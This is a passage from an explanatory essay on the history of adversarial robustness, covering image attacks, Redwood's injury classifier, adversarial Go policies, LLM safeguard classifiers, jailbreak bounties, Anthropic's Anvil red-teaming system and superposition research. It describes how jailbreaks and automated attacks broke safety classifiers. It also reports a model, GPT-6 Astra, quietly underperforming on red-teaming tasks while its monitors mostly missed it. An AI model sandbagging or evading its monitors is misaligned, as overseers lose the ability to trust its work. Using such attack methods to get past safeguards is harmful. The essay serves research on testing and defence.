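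The method works only as well as the attack in step 2. To check the attack, Mądry and colleagues ran it on a few images, from 100,000 random starting points each. The runs ended at many different points, but with similar losses. They conjectured that a network that withstood PGD would withstand any attack based on gradients. Training against the one-step attack, which needs less computation, did not work at their usual limits, because networks learned to resist that attack but still failed against PGD. Robustness also required large networks. Under adversarial training, some small ones gave the same answer for every image.

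On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the trained network classified 98.8% of the original images correctly and 89.3% under the strongest attack. On CIFAR-10 the figures were 87.3% and 45.8%. Mądry and colleagues called the second result "far from satisfactory" but concluded that secure neural networks were within reach, and invited others to attack theirs.

### Defences that failed

Other researchers proposed many defences, such as filtering the image first or detecting altered inputs. Most did well in their inventors' tests but poorly when other people tested them. By 2018, Carlini and two colleagues had shown in three papers that 18 published defences were less robust than reported.

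Robustness was usually overestimated because the attack used to test it was poor. Measured robust accuracy is only an upper bound, because an attack may miss adversarial examples that exist. A defence can make the gradients useless to one attack without removing the adversarial examples. One warning sign is a model that appears to do better against a more powerful attacker. This is impossible if both attacks work properly, because the stronger attacker can always do what the weaker one does.

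Carlini showed this on a defence published at a leading security conference. The classifier labelled about 92% of ordinary images correctly, and under its inventors' own attack it labelled all of the tested images correctly. An attack that improves accuracy is presumably pushing in the wrong direction, so Carlini changed one character of the code to reverse the direction, and accuracy fell to 5%.

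In 2020, researchers introduced a standard test called AutoAttack, which combines four attacks. The public leaderboard RobustBench uses it to score published models and replaces its result whenever someone finds a stronger attack. Four of the defences it lists have ordinary accuracy of about 90% and robust accuracy below 2%. The leaderboard also gives a consistent record of progress on CIFAR-10 at the limit of 8/255:

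| Year | Method | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Adversarial training by Mądry and colleagues | 44.0% |
| 2019 | A loss that trades ordinary accuracy against robustness | 53.1% |
| 2019 | Extra unlabelled images | 59.5% |
| 2020 | Extra images and a larger network | 65.9% |
| 2023 | 50 million synthetic images | 70.7% |
| 2024 | 300 million synthetic images and a larger network still | 73.7% |

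All the later models use some form of adversarial training. Robust accuracy rose by 22 points in the first three years and by 8 points in the next four. In October 2026, Brau and colleagues still gave 74% as the record, compared with 0% for an ordinary classifier.

Making models more robust also made them less accurate on unaltered images. *VanillaBench* (2026) compared robust CIFAR-10 models with ordinary ones of the same design and found that the robust models were 4.8 to 7.8 percentage points less accurate on these images.

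### Where the record leads

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues set the 2024 record in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, and also estimated how much further the same approach could go. They trained networks of many sizes on different amounts and qualities of synthetic data, then fitted curves to the results and extended them. The extended curves levelled off near 90% robust accuracy. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best chips of the time. Their record model used a little over 10²¹ operations, about a billionth as many.

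They then showed people the attacked images that had fooled their best network. On a small sample, they estimated that people would also score about 90% on the benchmark, because roughly one attacked image in ten no longer matched its label. In one case, a photograph labelled "horse" had changed enough that people no longer saw a horse. The pixel limit was supposed to guarantee that labels stayed valid, but an attack on a robust network has to change what the picture seems to show. A classifier would therefore have to give some answers that people consider wrong to get a perfect score.

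### Guarantees

Some researchers tried to end the cycle of broken defences with mathematical proof. A certified defence guarantees that no change below a stated size can alter the classifier's answer. One approach uses a program to check every permitted change to an image, but this problem is NP-complete for common networks, so exact checking quickly becomes impractical as networks grow. Another approach, randomised smoothing, classifies many noisy copies of the image and returns the most common answer. It works with any classifier, but it is slow and its guarantee holds only with high probability.

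The approach that Brau and colleagues favour limits how sharply a network can react. If its scores can never change by more than L times the distance the image moves, the network is L-Lipschitz, and its answer is safe within

radius = (highest score − second-highest score) / (L√2)

Distance here means the straight-line distance over all the pixel values together, unlike the limit on each pixel. If L is 1 and the highest score leads by 0.5, no change shorter than 0.5/√2, or about 0.35, can alter the answer. The size of the lead indicates little about robustness unless L is known. In an example from Brau and colleagues, an ordinary network's lead of 10.2 on one image vanished within a distance of about 0.07, while a 1-Lipschitz network's answer on the same image was guaranteed to hold up to a distance of 0.24.

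Guarantees have been much weaker than the results of adversarial training. One verified model from 2020 on RobustBench has a provable robust accuracy of 32.2% and classifies only 44.7% of ordinary images correctly. A certificate also shows only that the network's answer stays the same for nearby images, so a network that is wrong about one image may be provably wrong about all the images near it. The program that issues certificates can also be faulty. Researchers who formally checked one such program found errors that let it certify 98.42% of a set of test digits, even though attacks succeeded within the supposedly safe distance.

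### Did the pixel limit match any real threat?

More than fifty papers had justified their defences as security research. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) therefore looked for a real attacker who has to start from a randomly chosen image and make only changes that nobody can notice. They could not find a convincing example.

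The most popular example was an attacker who subtly alters a stop sign so that self-driving cars ignore it. Such an attacker doesn't need to be subtle, because covering the sign with a bag or knocking it down would work on every car. Signs also blow over in the wind, so a safe car has to cope with missing signs anyway. Other attackers aren't limited to small changes either. People who write malware can change their programs however they like, as long as the programs still do their damage. Spammers create their images from scratch. People who stream a boxing match illegally can crop the picture or film a television screen, because their viewers will put up with it.

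The pixel limit is also a poor measure of what people notice. Shifting a whole photograph sideways by one pixel is almost invisible, but it changes many pixel values by far more than the limit of 8.

Gilmer and colleagues proposed a simple check called the test set attack, in which the attacker submits unaltered images until the classifier gets one wrong. Many defences make this attack easier. Mądry's CIFAR-10 network misclassified 12.7% of unaltered images, compared with 4.8% for the same design with ordinary training, so an attacker would need about 8 attempts on average instead of 21.

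Gilmer and colleagues also tested whether robustness to tiny changes carried over to larger ones. Mądry's MNIST network was then the best defence on that dataset, and nobody had broken it under the rules it was designed for. When they changed only the background of each image, by as much as they liked, people could still read every digit, but the network's accuracy fell to zero. Drawing a single random line across the image also fooled the network, typically within six attempts, and required no knowledge of the network.

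According to the paper, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy meant the small-change version as a toy problem that would be easy to score, and hoped its solution would generalise. The best solutions turned out to optimise the score directly and did not seem to generalise.

Goodfellow, one of Gilmer's co-authors, disagreed with part of the argument. He thought a standard test set does not represent the conditions in which people use a model, and that an error an attacker can produce on demand matters more than one that is merely common. On this view, the right balance between ordinary and robust accuracy depends on how often attackers appear. In one comparison, a robust model was the better choice only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time. He also defended work on tiny changes as basic research that might help security later.

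The main defence of the pixel limit is that it sets a necessary but not sufficient test of security. An attacker with more freedom can still choose to make a tiny change, so a classifier that fails this test cannot be secure against stronger attackers. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, accept this and add that the limit let researchers compare methods on equal terms. The argument justifies using the test to reject classifiers, but it is a weaker reason to spend years raising scores, because a classifier that scores higher can remain just as exposed to visible changes, as the MNIST network was, and become more likely to fail on ordinary images.

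### What the toy problem showed about networks

The same experiments were more useful as science. In 2019, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues asked why adversarial examples exist. They altered each training image slightly until a network took it for some other class, and then changed the label to match. To a person, every new label was wrong, since an image labeled "cat" might still look exactly like a dog. But a new network trained on this dataset did far better than chance on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

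The new network could have learned this only from the tiny alterations, so they must have contained patterns that help to tell cats from dogs. Ilyas and colleagues concluded that networks rely on predictive but fragile features that people do not perceive. An adversarial example may therefore result from a real regularity in the data that the network's designers never intended it to use, rather than from a malfunction. The agent in CoinRun similarly learned to go right instead of looking for the coin.

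Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, explained adversarial examples geometrically. They started from random noise and followed the gradient until a network classified the image as, for instance, a cat with more than 90% confidence. They repeated this many times and measured how many independent directions the resulting images varied in. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the figure was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for real photographs of a single class. The images that the network classifies as cats therefore span nearly every dimension of image space, so any photograph, whatever it shows, lies close to one of them.

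The theory predicts that more robust networks should have smaller sets of this kind, and the researchers confirmed this across 18 networks. This is a correlation, so it doesn't establish that shrinking the sets would make a network robust. Even the most robust networks accepted vastly more images than people would. Salvatore and colleagues describe adversarial examples as a warm-up problem for alignment, in which a network has learned a concept that agrees with the human one on ordinary photographs but on almost no other images.

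*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) studied adversarially trained classifiers on ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs, and concluded that robust networks do not necessarily categorize images as people do, either.

### Verdicts from the field

Researchers who worked on the problem have judged the results harshly. Carlini counted more than 9,000 papers in ten years but saw "very limited progress" on a task that any five-year-old can do. He suggested that the problem may have been too hard, because researchers assumed an attacker who knows the model completely and controls every pixel. He advised alignment researchers to avoid problems that cannot be solved without also solving adversarial examples. He still thought it useful to imagine attackers, since a failure that a determined opponent cannot cause is very unlikely to happen by accident.

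Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, put most of the blame on how researchers worked. Researchers had pursued better benchmark numbers without testing their defences rigorously, and later evaluations often broke those defences with attacks that already existed when the defences were published. Rando and colleagues, including Carlini, also criticise careless testing and describe even the toy problem as largely unsolved.

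Neither group concludes that researchers should give up toy problems. Both think security research on language models has the opposite fault, with goals so vague that nobody can tell whether a defence works. Rando and colleagues accept two reasons for a paper, to expose a real vulnerability or to advance scientific understanding, and ask researchers to say which one they have. For the second, they recommend narrow, formal problems like the pixel limit, arguing that a field unable to solve those has little hope with harder ones. The history of CIFAR-10 gives them some support. Researchers made false claims for years, but the exact definition allowed others to refute them, and the standard test introduced in 2020 made the later lack of progress clear.

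That record matters less to people who wanted the work to help with alignment. The AI researcher Alex Ray recalled whole rooms of conference posters on small variations of these attacks and defences. Nearly all of them claimed some benefit to safety, alignment or generalisation, and Ray thought almost all of those claims were wrong. Ray also worried that training a model on the errors researchers can find would leave it with only the errors they can't find.

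The restatement itself explains much of the gap. Adversarial training needs a list of permitted attacks and a correct label for every altered input. For photographs, the pixel limit supplies both. When a capable agent searches for actions that a reward model overrates, nobody can say in advance how far it will search, and if it finds an action unlike anything people have judged, there is no similar action whose label can be reused. Ray nonetheless thought that adversarial training had a place among general research tools. Safety researchers later applied it to language models and to rare but serious failures, where people had to supply the labels themselves.

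## Adversarial training applied to rare and serious failures

Alignment researchers worried less about misclassified images than about failures that are rare and very harmful, such as an assistant that answers millions of questions properly and then helps one person build a weapon. Ordinary training may never include an example of such a failure, so the failure goes uncorrected. Adversarial training seemed a natural remedy because it searches for inputs on which a model fails. In 2022, Redwood Research tried it on text, without any equivalent of the limit on pixel changes used for images.

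### Filtering injuries out of stories

In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) considered systems that must do an ordinary task well and never cause a certain kind of catastrophe. They assumed that people can recognise the catastrophe if they look closely, but cannot check every output. Labellers might check tens of thousands during training, but not the hundreds of millions the system produces afterwards.

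Their stand-in for a catastrophe was a sentence of fiction in which somebody gets hurt. The system read three sentences from a story and had to add a fourth that introduced no physical injury. One language model proposed sentences, and a smaller network, the classifier, estimated the probability that each described an injury. The software threw away any sentence above a threshold and asked for another. The researchers trained the classifier in four stages:

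1. They started with 166,210 labelled passages, mostly from fan fiction, about a tenth of which contained injuries.
2. Contractors wrote passages that described an injury but that the classifier rated below 5%.
3. GPT-3 paraphrased these passages, and the researchers kept the paraphrases that still fooled the classifier.
4. Contractors searched again with a tool that suggested changes to the wording.

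After each round of attack, the researchers trained a new classifier on all the examples collected so far. People had to label all the new examples, because changing one word can make a harmless sentence describe an injury.

The training roughly doubled the time contractors needed to find a failure. The average time to fool the classifier rose from 20 to 44 minutes without the tool, and from 13 to 26 minutes with it.

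Adversarial training made no measurable difference on passages that weren't selected to be difficult. The original and final classifiers each missed two of the 2,447 injuries in a test set of about 100,000 passages. Both did well because the researchers had set a very strict threshold, rejecting any sentence with more than about a 0.2% chance of describing an injury. That threshold also rejected about a quarter of harmless passages. This hardly mattered for stories, since the generator could write another sentence, and readers liked the filtered stories about as well as the unfiltered ones.

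Two misses are too few to distinguish one good classifier from another. If a classifier misses a fraction p of injuries, the chance that it catches n in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when n is about 3/p. So to show with 95% confidence that the classifier misses fewer than one injury in a million, the researchers would need to test it on about three million injuries without a miss. Injuries made up 2.4% of the test passages, so people would have to label more than 120 million passages. Ziegler and colleagues therefore also measured how long it takes someone to find a failure when deliberately looking for one.

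### The researchers revise their account

Redwood Research had reported its results in a blog post in May 2022. By September, the paper's first author had published a much less favourable assessment, *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* (dmz, 2022). The project had aimed to build a system that never, as far as anyone could tell, produced text describing an injury. Redwood now said that it had fallen well short of this aim, that the tone of its May post had been "too positive", and that it regretted the misleading impression.

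Follow-up tests supported the change of mind. In about 40 minutes, a team member used the tool to write a passage containing "His eyes exploded, and he died instantly", followed by irrelevant text. The classifier gave the passage a 0.10% probability of describing an injury, which was low enough to let it through. The classifier had also barely learned from the adversarial examples. At an ordinary threshold of 50%, it passed more than 99% of a held-out set of the contractors' rewritten passages, most of which described injuries.

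The contractors' incentives were part of the problem. The researchers had asked them to get the classifier's estimate as low as possible, so they wrote borderline cases, such as a remark implying that somebody's throat had been cut the day before, and the classifier never trained on the worst failures. The researchers had also retrained it only once while collecting the final round of examples, so contractors could keep reusing a trick that worked. Redwood suspected that much of the measured gain came from the classifier learning to recognise the style of the attacks, and expected the same to happen with far more capable models.

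Redwood's most important criticism was that the task tested the wrong kind of failure. The classifier, with 304 million weights, missed injuries because it did not understand the text, and a larger one would have missed fewer. The original worry, however, was about systems that understand what they are doing. Redwood proposed studying catastrophes that only a competent model could cause, for instance by training a generator not to write vivid descriptions of injuries. It also did not consider the project a proper negative result, since better choices in training might have changed the outcome.

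### Superhuman Go programs

If the classifier failed for lack of understanding, more capable systems might be more robust. Go is a good test of this because the best programs play far better than any human.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained opponents to beat KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. The opponents won more than 97% of their games against KataGo running at superhuman settings. They won by luring it into serious blunders, not by playing Go well. The same strategy beat other superhuman programs without further training, and human experts could learn it and win without a computer's help.

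Nobody had designed KataGo to resist adversarial opponents, so perhaps a modest effort would fix the problem. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) thought Go unusually favourable for a defender. An opponent can choose only among legal moves, the game is already a contest, and a program need not play worse against ordinary opponents to resist adversarial ones. The known attack was also easy to describe. It usually relied on KataGo misjudging a group of stones that formed a ring, which people can easily teach a beginner to handle.

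They tested three defences:

- KataGo's developer had begun some of its practice games from positions typical of the attack. The resulting program defended well against the original opponent.
- In nine rounds of adversarial training, the researchers trained KataGo against the latest opponent and then trained the opponent against the improved KataGo. The final version usually beat all the earlier opponents.
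- They replaced KataGo's type of network with a vision transformer, a different design, in case the old design was to blame.

All three failed against newly trained opponents. The table gives results for the first two. A program's search is the number of positions it examines before each move, and KataGo needs only 64 to play at a superhuman level.

| Defence | KataGo's search | New opponent's win rate | Opponent's training compute, as a share of KataGo's |
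|---|---|---|---|
| Practice positions, December 2023 version | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| Practice positions, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% | Not stated here |
| Nine rounds of training | 512 | 81% | Under 5% |
| Nine rounds of training | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |

Training and more search both helped, but neither removed the weakness. Most of the successful opponents still used a ring of stones, with differences in shape that people find trivial. KataGo had learned to recognise the rings it had seen, but its judgement of rings in general was still flawed. Tseng and colleagues suspected that self-play was the cause. A program that practises only against itself never meets an opponent who plays strangely, so its training may never expose the flaw in how it judges the positions that result.

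These results are strong evidence that performing well on ordinary inputs does not guarantee robustness, even in a narrow game where the kind of attack is known in advance. They are weaker evidence about language models, which learn from varied human writing and can be warned of a trick in plain words. But the opponents resemble an agent trained against a fixed reward model.

### Classifiers around language models

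AI labs now use a setup much like Redwood's story filter. One classifier checks users' prompts, another checks the model's output, and the software stops the conversation if either flags something dangerous. The classifiers are mainly meant to block help with biological and chemical weapons. Developers most want to prevent universal jailbreaks, prompts that need little adjustment to get forbidden answers to many different questions.

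*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes Anthropic's version. The researchers wrote a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, and a language model used it to generate training examples for the classifiers. People then spent more than 3,000 hours red-teaming an early prototype, meaning that they tried to break it on the company's behalf. None found a universal jailbreak that got the model to answer most of the test questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would. A later version, which this red-teaming did not cover, raised the refusal rate for ordinary requests by 0.38 percentage points and the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%.

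Anthropic then invited the public to try to get past its defenses. According to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, 339 people took part in more than 300,000 chats, and four teams shared $55,000. One team passed all eight levels with a universal jailbreak.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reduced both the computing required and the refusals of harmless requests. Its final system first applies a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the language model's internal activity, and sends only suspicious exchanges to classifiers that need more computing. The system used a fortieth of the computing needed to run a single large classifier on every exchange, and it refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic. Redwood's filter had rejected harmless passages about 500 times as often, a rate no company could accept in a commercial assistant. Red-teamers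 attacked the new system for more than 1,700 hours. Because earlier versions had faced different amounts of attack, the researchers compared versions by the number of serious flaws found per thousand queries.

A system's resistance to human attackers turned out to be an unreliable guide to its resistance to automated attacks. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, developed an automated attack that broke both Anthropic's classifiers and an OpenAI input classifier, using only feedback on whether each input was blocked. The institute noted that over 3,700 hours of human attacks on Anthropic's system had previously produced one full success.

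Companies therefore do not rely on classifiers alone. In October 2024, Anthropic published a plan for four layers of protection, including slower monitoring after the fact and rapid retraining when somebody finds a jailbreak. The layers help only where the company switches them on. In August 2026, The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that the classifiers had not covered contractors' conversations for eleven months, a gap that no measure of robustness would have revealed.

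### Automated red-teaming

Anthropic also runs bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws. In February 2026, it set a goal of building an internal method that would find at least as much as all the bounty participants together. On October 19, Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* announced that the company had met this goal. Anthropic had compared an automated system with the bounties it ran on its biological weapons classifiers between April and September. Radar Digital's *Anthropic outperforms humans in 23 of 24 safety tests* reported that the system did better than people in 23 of 24 tests and needed no more than 48 hours.

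The company gave more detail in November, when it named the system Anvil. Anvil runs many copies of Claude in parallel, each adapting to the target's replies. According to 智东西's *Anthropic新AI红客来了！* (2026), a Chinese report on the announcement, the 24 tests paired each of eight forbidden questions with each of three generations of classifier, and the remaining test was a tie. In one bounty, people had spent 430 hours over more than seven weeks and found a serious jailbreak for only one of the eight questions.

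People still found kinds of attack that Anvil missed. When Anthropic sorted the attacks into 54 kinds, people and Anvil had both found 30 of them, people alone had found 18, and Anvil alone had found six. Anvil appears to have had an advantage over real attackers, because it has tools for probing the classifiers' scores.

The testing succeeded, but the classifiers did poorly and failed within two days. They did make attacks take more work. On a separate set of hacking tasks, Anvil needed up to 28 times as many messages when the target's safeguards were on. The extra work can be useful because it deters some attackers and gives the company more time to notice the others, but it falls far short of Redwood's goal of a system that never fails.

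Anthropic also used Anvil to improve classifiers that stop users from extracting a model's hidden reasoning. When the researchers replayed a fixed set of old attacks, the share that got through fell from 31.5% to 0.4%. But when they let Anvil adapt to the new classifiers, it needed only about three times as many requests as before. In real traffic, the success rate of extraction attempts fell from 18.6% to 8.1% for one model and from 33.8% to zero for another, though other safeguards had also changed.

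An automated search works well only if the model running it is capable and actually tries. 智东西 reports that Anvil succeeded more often when a stronger Claude model ran it, so greater ability helps the attacker as well as the defender. Kovacs (2026), in *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks*, reported that GPT-6 Astra had underperformed on safety research tasks and that OpenAI's monitors had mostly missed it. If such a model fails to break a defence, its developers cannot assume that the defence is sound.

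### What came from the image work

The most useful inherited rule was that an attack must be allowed to adapt to the defence. The replayed attacks would have made Anthropic's new classifiers look almost perfect, just as old attacks had made many image defences look stronger than they were. Developers now make an effort to give testers an advantage. For example, Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes giving US and UK government testers direct access to classifier scores.

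Adversarial training also carried over, in the loose sense of finding failures and retraining on them. For text, though, people or another model must supply the labels, and the search covers only what the attackers think of.

The pixel limit did not carry over to text, which has no small distance within which the meaning is sure to stay the same. Researchers therefore have to write down what counts as a failure. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), for instance, tested two Claude models on 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories. Certificates also depend on such a distance, and the published accounts of these classifiers include no certificates, only reports of how much effort an attack took.

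Most of this work concerns deliberate attackers, but rare failures can also happen by chance. Rahn, Qi and colleagues pointed out in *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character* (2026) that fixed tests miss rare failures, while automated searches often find strange prompts that no real user would write. They searched instead for ordinary kinds of question that lead a model to break its developers' rules. Their search is closer to the original problem than work on altered photographs or jailbreaks.

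### The two phases judged together

Image researchers considered only inputs that closely resembled a labelled photograph. Redwood allowed unrestricted inputs again, but still chose a failure that people could recognise at a glance and that came from misunderstanding. The safeguard classifiers address a real danger, but only in the subjects their developers have listed, and they guard mainly against users who misuse a model rather than against a model with harmful aims of its own.

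The scores on CIFAR-10 did not help once researchers restored what the pixel limit had left out. But the image work had also shown that a defence trained on known attacks tends to fail against new ones, and this held for injuries in stories and rings of stones in Go. Anvil's results suggest that it still holds, to a lesser degree, for commercial classifiers. Researchers who knew the history of the image defences had good reason to expect this.

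Developers use the results. Anthropic has deployed models with these classifiers since May 2025, and it tests and retrains them as the image researchers eventually learned to do. The testing methods proved more useful than any particular defence. Ordinary computer security deserves some of the credit, since it used bug bounties and layered protection long before.

Thousands of image researchers worked on adversarial examples for reasons unrelated to advanced AI. Redwood's project and the Go studies came from safety organisations, and probably no one else would have spent months training a network to detect every injury in fan fiction. Companies would have filtered their models' output anyway to protect their reputations, but they would have had less reason to pay people for thousands of hours of attacks on a filter for content about biological weapons.

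## Understanding a network recast as a toy model of how it stores features

Classifiers and red-teaming evaluate a model's behaviour, so they are little help against a model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test and pursues some other goal the rest of the time. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside neural networks, originally hoped to tell from a model's computation whether the model was deceiving people or pursuing a goal nobody had given it.

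*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) explained what such an inspection would require. To show that a model will never deliberately deceive anyone, someone would need a complete list of its features, the properties of the input that it represents internally. They could then check that no combination of features produces deception. Finding some parts that don't produce deception would not be enough. A complete list might also reveal dangers nobody had thought to look for. Most of the researchers worked at Anthropic, and they included Dario Amodei and Chris Olah, who had also co-written "Concrete Problems in AI Safety".

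### Neurons with several meanings

The obvious place to look for features is in a network's units, or neurons, because if each neuron had one meaning, a list of neurons would be a list of features. Some neurons in image classifiers do have one meaning, such as those that respond to curves, but many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in an image classifier that responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars, and another in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. As far as researchers could tell in 2022, neurons with one clear meaning were rare in large language models.

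One possible explanation was superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions. A layer's activations are a list of numbers, so they mark a point in a space with one dimension per neuron. Elhage and colleagues thought of each feature as a direction in that space. Earlier work on words gave this idea some support. Subtracting the numbers for "man" from those for "king" and adding those for "woman" gives a result close to the numbers for "queen".

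A space with n dimensions can fit only n directions at right angles to one another. But if the angles can differ slightly from 90 degrees, the number of directions that fit grows exponentially with n. A network could therefore store far more features than it has neurons, though with some interference, because each active feature would make others look slightly active.

Nobody had clearly shown that networks store more features than they have dimensions, and it was hard to check in a real language model because its true features were unknown. Elhage and colleagues therefore built tiny networks and chose the features themselves. This turned a question about deception into one about how a small network stores a list of numbers in fewer dimensions.

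### The toy model

The input x is a list of n numbers, one for each feature. Each number is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network squeezes the list into m numbers, where m is smaller than n, and then tries to recover the original:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

W is a table of weights with one column for each feature, and column Wᵢ is the direction that represents feature i. To read the features back out, the network uses Wᵀ, the same table with its rows and columns swapped. The bias b contains one adjustable number for each feature, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The network is an autoencoder whose code is smaller than its input.

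Training reduces the squared error, weighted by the importance Iᵢ of each feature:

L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

A feature's importance represents how much it would help a real network with its task. In one experiment, 20 features shared five dimensions, and each feature was 0.7 times as important as the one before.

Without the ReLU, the network stored only the five most important features, each in its own dimension, however rarely features were active. With the ReLU, it did the same as long as features were usually active. As they became rarer, the network began to store more of them in overlapping directions. The less important features overlapped first, and eventually they all did.

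The loss has a simple form when just one feature is active, at its full value of 1:

Σᵢ Iᵢ (1 − ReLU(‖Wᵢ‖² + bᵢ))² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ ReLU(Wⱼ·Wᵢ + bⱼ)²

The first sum falls as the network stores more features. The second sum measures interference, the false reading for feature j when only feature i is active. The product Wⱼ·Wᵢ is the overlap between the two features' directions. For directions of length 1, it is 1 if they are identical, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Because the ReLU turns a negative reading into zero, features that point away from each other do not interfere unless they are active together.

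### Five features in two dimensions

Elhage and colleagues illustrated this with a network that had two dimensions in which to store five features. When the features were always active, the network stored only two of them. When each was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, as directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

Neighbouring corners of a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so their directions overlap by cos 72°, or about 0.31. Corners that are not neighbours are 144 degrees apart and overlap by −0.81. Suppose that every direction has length 1, the bias is zero, and only feature 1 is active, with a value of 1. The network then gives these readings:

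| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 | Feature 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the ReLU | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| After the ReLU | 1 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0.31 |

The ReLU removes the negative overlap but leaves a false reading of 0.31 for each neighbour. A negative bias can remove that too. With a bias of −0.45 and directions of length 1.2, the reading for feature 1 is 1 and the others are all zero. However, weak signals then come out too weak. If feature 1 has a value of 0.5, its reading is only 0.28. The trained networks fell between these two settings, with a slight negative bias and slightly longer directions.

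The arrangement fails when the wrong features are active together. If features 1 and 3 both have a value of 1 and there is no bias, each gets a reading of 0.19, while feature 2, which is absent, gets 0.62. Sparsity matters because it makes features less likely to be active together. Two or more of the five features are active together in 81% of cases if each is active half the time, but in only 8% if each is active a tenth of the time.

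### Sudden changes

The switch from one arrangement to another can be abrupt, and Elhage and colleagues compared it to a phase change, such as water freezing. Their simplest case has two features and one dimension. The network can store one feature and ignore the other, or store both in opposite directions, which works unless both are active at once.

Suppose the first feature has importance 1, the second has importance I, and each is active with probability p. If the network ignores the second feature and always guesses its average value, the expected loss is

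I (p/3 − p²/4)

If the two features share the dimension, with no bias, the expected loss is

(1 + I) p²/6

Sharing causes an error only when both features are active, which happens with probability p². Both readings are then too low by the smaller of the two values, whose square is 1/6 on average. When the features are equally important, sharing gives the lower loss if p is below 4/7, or about 57%. When the second feature is a tenth as important, it is worth storing only if p is below 16%. The better of the two arrangements switches abruptly at the threshold.

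The researchers found such boundaries both in their calculations and in trained networks. Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved this case exactly, without biases, and found that the change is gradual in one part of the range. Researchers at Redwood Research and OpenAI also reproduced some of the main results. The Redwood group found that the boundaries look quite different when another function replaces the ReLU.

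With 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the toy model arranged the features in regular shapes. Each feature gets half a dimension in a pair of opposites, two thirds in a triangle, and two fifths in a pentagon. Elhage and colleagues thought this pattern seemed "too elegant to be true" and was probably at least partly specific to the toy model.

"Toy Models of Superposition" also showed that a network can calculate with features in superposition as well as store them. Computing the absolute value of one feature takes two neurons if features don't share neurons, so 40 neurons can handle 20 features. When features were rare enough, 40 neurons computed useful approximations for more than 40 of them, and every neuron became polysemantic. Superposition also made the toy networks more than three times as vulnerable to adversarial examples, because an attacker could change the reading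 for one feature by slightly altering many others that overlapped with it.

### What the toy assumed

The toy made the problem manageable by assuming several things about features:

- **They are known.** The experimenters wrote the list. In a real model nobody has it, and researchers don't even agree on what a feature is. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions and worked with the idea that a feature is any property to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron.
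- **They are independent.** In most of the experiments, whether one feature was active had no bearing on the others. The researchers did try a few sets of features that always or never occurred together. Features that occurred together ended up at right angles if there was room and side by side if not, and sometimes merged into one. Features that never occurred together pointed in opposite directions.
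- **They are sparse.** This is plausible for language, since very few words in a large collection of text refer to any particular person.
- **Each is a direction.** A feature that a network represented in some other way would not fit the equations.

The toy model was also trained to reproduce its input with a small squared error, whereas a language model is trained to predict the next token. It contained nothing like an intention. Even with a complete list of features, researchers would still have to work out which combination of them amounted to deceiving somebody.

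### From the toy to a tool

Elhage and colleagues saw three ways forward: training models without superposition, finding the feature directions in an ordinary model after it has been trained, or combining the two.

Anthropic tried the first approach by training networks in which only one neuron could be active at a time. This rules out superposition, but the neurons were still polysemantic, and Anthropic gave the approach up. Bricken and colleagues explained the result with a single neuron and four equally likely situations, A to D, each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts the next token perfectly in A but must guess among three tokens otherwise, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it fires for both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours the neuron with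 two meanings, so superposition is not the only reason that neurons have several meanings. The toy model had not revealed this problem, which depends on the loss that language models use.

The second approach is a version of an older problem, called sparse coding or dictionary learning, which is to find a large set of patterns such that any example can be reproduced from just a few of them. Several groups, including Lee Sharkey and colleagues in 2022, tried a simple method called the sparse autoencoder. The toy model squeezed many features into a few dimensions, and the sparse autoencoder is meant to reverse this.

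1. Run a language model on a large amount of text and record the activations x of one layer at each token.
2. An encoder computes a strength for each feature: fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ·x + bᵢ).
3. A decoder rebuilds the activations by adding up the features' directions dᵢ in proportion to their strengths: x̂ = c + Σᵢ fᵢ dᵢ.
4. Gradient descent adjusts e, b, d and c to reduce the loss:

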